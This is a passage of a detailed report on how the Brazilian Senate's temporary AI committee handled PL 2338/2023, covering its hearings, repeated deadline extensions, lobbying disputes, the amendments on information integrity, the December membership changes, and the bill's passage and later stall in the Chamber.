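Ana Luíza Gomes lists 14 legislators who spoke at the hearings. At least three were deputies, so no more than 11 were senators. Her list includes only five of the committee's 13 original full members: the three officers, plus Contarato and Oliveira. Valentim and Veneziano are not on it, despite their stake in the older bills. Other senators may have attended without speaking, or sent staff.

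### What the hearings changed

The clearest evidence that the hearings affected the text comes from Wagner Meira Júnior, a professor at the Federal University of Minas Gerais. He spoke at the health hearing in October 2023 and again on 2 July 2024, when he said that the text had improved greatly since October. He thanked the committee for including academia in several places, noting, for example, that the text now treated research and development separately from commercial operation and created a committee of AI experts and scientists. Academics had been the largest group in the first round, so they plausibly influenced both changes, but he did not say which speaker or hearing had prompted them.

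Ana Luíza Gomes argues more broadly that concerns raised by experts and civil society led senators to write new bills, which the committee then absorbed. Her examples are PL 3592/2023 and PL 266/2024. The hearings cannot explain PL 3592/2023, because the Senate sent it to the CTIA two months before they began. The timing allows for a link to PL 266/2024, which covers AI in certain professions. Gomes also compares the jurists' draft with the committee's text and matches the changes to subjects from the hearings. These matches don't show that the hearings caused the changes, since lobbying, written notes and senators' own amendments dealt with the same subjects.

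The last of the July hearings, with 11 speakers, took place on 3 July. Gomes read a revised report to the committee the following day, which left little time for the July hearings to influence it.

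## Extended deadlines, postponed votes and the final agreement

The committee voted 478 days after the Senate created it, almost four times the 120 days Pacheco had requested. The full Senate extended the committee's deadline five times.

Under article 76 of the internal rules, a temporary committee ends when it finishes its task, when its time runs out or when the annual session of Congress closes. A committee that is running out of time can ask for a fixed extension of up to a year. Congress's recesses, from 23 December to 1 February and in the second half of July, don't count toward the time limit.

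Because recess days did not count toward the deadline, the committee's first extension lasted until about 23 May 2024. If they had counted, it would have expired in mid-April, before the committee met on 24 April and the Senate renewed the deadline on 14 May. The next extension, of 55 days, ended on about 17 July, the last day before the winter recess.

| Request | Approved | Requested by | Length | Texts presented before the next extension |
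|---|---|---|---|---|
| RQS 1102/2023 | 12 Dec 2023 | Viana | 120 days | Preliminary text, 24 April |
| RQS 329/2024 | 14 May 2024 | Viana | 55 days | Report, 18 June; revision, 4 July |
| RQS 534/2024 | 17 July 2024 | Pacheco | 60 days | None |
| RQS 645/2024 | 11 Sept 2024 | Pontes | 60 days | None |
| RQS 754/2024 | 13 Nov 2024 | Pontes | Not given in the log's entries | Revisions, 28 Nov and 3 Dec |

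The log entries published by Senado Federal also include no reasons for the extensions. Gomes gave a general reason on 28 November 2024, when he told the committee that every sector had appealed for more time to discuss and analyse the text (meeting transcript, Senado Federal, *23ª*, 2024).

### From the first draft to the July postponement

After its last hearing of 2023, on 1 November, the committee did not meet again until 24 April 2024, when Gomes presented a preliminary text. He took suggestions until 8 May. Three deputies and Alexandre Padilha, Lula's minister for relations with Congress, spoke at the April meeting, according to Senado Federal's *Ata da 15ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024). One of the deputies, Orlando Silva, hoped the two chambers could agree on the Senate's text so that the Chamber of Deputies would not need to write its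 own.

Gomes read his full report on 18 June. Contarato and Weverton asked for time to examine it, and Viana granted a collective review, a pause for all members to study the text. The rules allow only one such review, lasting at most five days. Gomes read a revised version on 4 July, and Viana gave the senators a few more days.

At the next meeting, on 9 July, Viana refused to hold the vote. According to the transcript, Senado Federal's *21ª* (2024), he said the decision was his as chair and the committee would not vote until it had cleared up the disputed points one by one. He argued that a very controversial text would not advance on the Senate floor or in the Chamber.

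Viana expected the vote to come after the October municipal elections. He thought an earlier vote very unlikely because senators would be busy with campaigns in their home states, according to Congresso em Foco's *Presidente de comissão quer empurrar regulamentação de inteligência artificial*. Gomes replied that the committee could still reach an agreement and vote at any time.

Viana was a prospective candidate for mayor of Belo Horizonte. Gomes mentioned this on 9 July, but only to explain why Pontes had chaired most of the committee's debates.

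On the same day, Viana asked the Senate for another 156 days. This request never came to a vote. Senado Federal's *Requerimento n° 513, de 2024* (2024) records that it lapsed on 17 July, when the Senate approved a competing request from Pacheco. The Senate's presidency had changed the extension in Pacheco's request to 60 days during the session, according to Senado Federal's *Requerimento n° 534, de 2024* (2024).

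Excluding the recess, the 60-day period ended in late September, before the elections, while a 156-day period would have run into February 2025. Pacheco's term as Senate president ended at the start of that February, so he had some reason to prefer the shorter period, but Gomes said Pacheco had never pressed him to hurry. The shorter deadline did not bring the vote forward, because Pontes obtained another 60 days in September.

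### The arguments over delay

The senators who wanted more time had different complaints about the text. Izalci Lucas, an alternate who had moved from the PSDB to the PL, worried about innovation, citing a report by the National Confederation of Industry (CNI) and similar concerns from other business associations. He argued that the bill regulated the technology instead of its uses, and that young Brazilian developers would do the same work from abroad. When Viana answered that the committee had heard every sector, Izalci said it had not met their demands. He also suggested that the Supreme Court wanted a quick vote for reasons unrelated to AI, but gave no evidence.

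Marcos Rogério, another PL alternate, was more concerned about speech. He said he had gone through the text article by article and found that much of it dealt with online networks and disinformation, and less of it with AI itself. Pontes thought a list of high-risk uses written into the law would soon be out of date. He also said most senators did not know the subject, but warned that the discussion could not go on forever.

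Gomes had a more tactical reason to accept the delay. A text approved that week would have waited through the recess and might then have stalled in the Chamber, as several other bills passed by the Senate already had. He added that the opposition could at one point have forced a text through the committee, and that the government could have done so later. He said that forcing a text through was not the goal, and that he wanted the senators to be clear about what they were trying to achieve.

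Critics of the delay blamed lobbying. Brasil de Fato, a left-wing news outlet, reported that the July vote failed because of pressure from technology companies and the CNI, and resistance from the right and far right. On 3 December, Data Privacy Brasil called the manoeuvres of powerful industry sectors extremely worrying in its *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024). It supported Gomes's November text despite what it considered setbacks for workers' rights. The group had a stake in the outcome because its founder, Bruno Bioni, had sat on the Commission of Jurists and helped Gomes with the text.

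Viana granted the delay but made some of the critics' arguments himself. He said the various sectors would try to control the bill if senators let them. The confederation Izalci had cited, he said, had obtained nine of the ten changes it requested and was now making a controversy out of the tenth. He also accused some opponents of making money on social media by stirring up fears of censorship.

The CNI clearly influenced the debate, since Izalci argued from its report, but it is harder to show that the CNI caused the postponement. Viana said he gave the extra time out of respect for the senators, and Marcos Rogério's objections about speech did not depend on the industry's complaints about cost. But Congresso em Foco's *Comissão do Senado adia mais uma vez votação de regulação*, like the bill's supporters, attributes the delays to a deadlock with business and the large technology companies.

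The extra time helped industry. Between the July meeting and the revision of 28 November, the committee met only once, for a hearing on self-regulation, so most of the work took place in private negotiations. The revised text changed the preliminary risk assessment from a requirement to a good practice. Gomes also accepted Izalci's amendment removing large-scale use as a criterion for high risk. By 5 December he could say that the CNI had indicated its agreement with the text, and he thanked it along with banks, artists and Coalizão Direitos na Rede.

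### The last week

On 28 November, Viana set the vote for 3 December and allowed new amendments until the day before. Senators filed 49 more, bringing the total to 198. Gomes's next revision reached the agenda at 12:40 on 3 December, seven minutes before the time given for the meeting, according to Senado Federal's *Pauta da 24ª Reunião da CTIA, em 3 de dezembro de 2024* (2024).

The committee did not vote that day either. Government and opposition senators had objected to two points in the text, and Gomes gave both sides 48 hours to respond, Congresso em Foco reported. Viana said the committee would vote on 5 December with or without a consensus.

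Congresso em Foco did not name the two points, but they may have been amendments 153 and 157, both by Marcos Rogério. On 5 December, Randolfe Rodrigues of the PT, the government's leader in Congress, singled them out as changes he wanted to debate again on the Senate floor. The transcript is Senado Federal's *24ª* (2024).

Amendment 153 led Gomes to remove several passages on the integrity of information:

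- AI systems used by internet applications came off the high-risk list. ANPR (2024), the federal prosecutors' association, described these as the algorithms of social networks.
- Regulators could no longer add a use to that list because it threatened the integrity of information, freedom of expression, the democratic process or political pluralism.
- An article that linked generative AI to the integrity of information disappeared.

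Amendment 157 added a clause to prevent readings of the law that would restrict freedom of expression.

The 48-hour pause probably produced only some of these concessions. Gomes had already accepted part of amendment 153 in the 3 December version. A comparison with Senado Federal's *Resultado da 24ª Reunião da CTIA, em 5 de dezembro de 2024* (2024) shows that his lists of accepted amendments for 3 and 5 December differ only by amendment 157. He may also have accepted more of amendment 153 during the pause, which the lists would not show.

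Marcos Rogério objected that the term "integrity" was too vague. He asked who would decide which information was reliable, precise or consistent, and warned of a "ministry of truth". Humberto Costa of the PT called this an artificial disagreement. He argued that the bill dealt with the companies that produce AI, not with people who spread false stories, and that someone who pays for an AI-written article should receive accurate information.

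Marcos Rogério said the passage on integrity had been removed, while Rodrigues praised Gomes for including the principle. Gomes's list of deletions covers the specific provisions above, so a general reference to integrity may have remained.

The committee approved the report on 5 December, after a 78-minute meeting. Viana said there was a consensus and called a symbolic vote, with no roll call. Gomes had fully accepted 27 of the 194 amendments that had not been withdrawn, and partly accepted another 57.

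### What each side obtained

| Side | Obtained | Gave up or left for the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Approval before the end of the year; copyright protection; a high-risk list that regulators can extend | The provisions on internet applications and information integrity; human review of automated decisions about workers |
| Centre | Efraim Filho's copyright amendment; periodic studies on updating the law, partly in response to Trad | Trad's proposed rules for interactive AI |
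| Opposition | The changes from amendments 153 and 157; lighter assessment duties; limits on regulators' discretion | Moving the copyright rules into a separate law |

Viana also obtained incentives for data centres. Izalci, who had asked in July for the vote to be postponed, thanked Gomes for accepting ten of his amendments. Rodrigo Cunha of Podemos complained that Gomes had rejected most of his.

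The opposition won most of the concessions in the final week. The government could accept them because the floor vote was still to come, and Rogério Carvalho said the remaining differences could wait until then. Another reason, according to Chico Rodrigues, was that Lula's government needed to deliver the bill. The government's senators had their clearest success on copyright. Marcos Rogério agreed that creators needed protection but thought it belonged in copyright law, and he chose not to press the point in committee.

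### The replacements before the vote

In the committee's first change of full member in 2024, André Amaral held Efraim Filho's seat from June until October, when Efraim returned to the Senate. Five more changes came within four days in December, according to Senado Federal's membership list.

| Date | Seat | Left | Joined | Nominated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Dec | Full member | Fabiano Contarato | Humberto Costa (PT) | Resistência Democrática bloc |
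| 4 Dec | Full member | Daniella Ribeiro | Zenaide Maia (PSD) | Resistência Democrática bloc |
| 4 Dec | Full member | Weverton | Leila Barros (PDT) | Independência bloc |
| 5 Dec | Alternate | Alessandro Vieira | Randolfe Rodrigues (PT) | Democracia bloc |
| 5 Dec | Alternate | Cid Gomes | Beto Faro (PT) | Resistência Democrática bloc |

The timing suggests that the government was securing votes. Three of the five newcomers belonged to Lula's party, and one led the government in Congress. Costa, Maia and Rodrigues all attended on 5 December and spoke in favour of the report. Rodrigues's appointment stands out because the MDB's leadership gave an alternate's place to a senator from another party.

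The membership changes did not alter the party balance among the full members. Costa, Maia and Barros each replaced a colleague from the same party, and all three of those colleagues had already counted as likely government votes. The alternates could vote only if full members were absent, and in the end the committee did not count votes.

The two explanations also overlap, since replacing an ally who cannot attend both covers an absence and secures a vote. No source establishes the reason for the December changes. The membership list mentions Efraim's return but does not explain the changes, and no senator explained them at the meeting on 5 December.

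### Passage, closure and the bill in the Chamber

Immediately after approving the report, the committee passed two urgency requests, one from Rodrigues and one from Carvalho, to speed up the bill's floor consideration. The full Senate granted urgency the same day. Rodrigues had hoped for a final vote that day, but senators wanted more time to study the text, according to Congresso em Foco's *Senado deixa votação de projeto que regulamenta inteligência artificial para próxima semana* (2024).

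On 10 December, five party and bloc leaders requested a special debate on PL 2338/2023 (Senado Federal, *Requerimento n° 877, de 2024*, 2024). Three were from the opposition parties PL and Novo, but the other two were Jorge Kajuru, leader of the PSB, a party in Lula's government, and Styvenson Valentim, a CTIA member. The Senate passed the bill that day. On 17 December it closed the committee and archived Pacheco's original request, on the grounds that the committee had fulfilled its purpose.

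The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies, where Aguinaldo Ribeiro of the PP became rapporteur. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote because the text was not ready and he wanted to reach an understanding with the Senate first (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). In July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that the vote would wait until after that year's elections. On 25 August 2026, more than 20 months after the Senate passed the bill, Ribeiro was still its rapporteur, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026).
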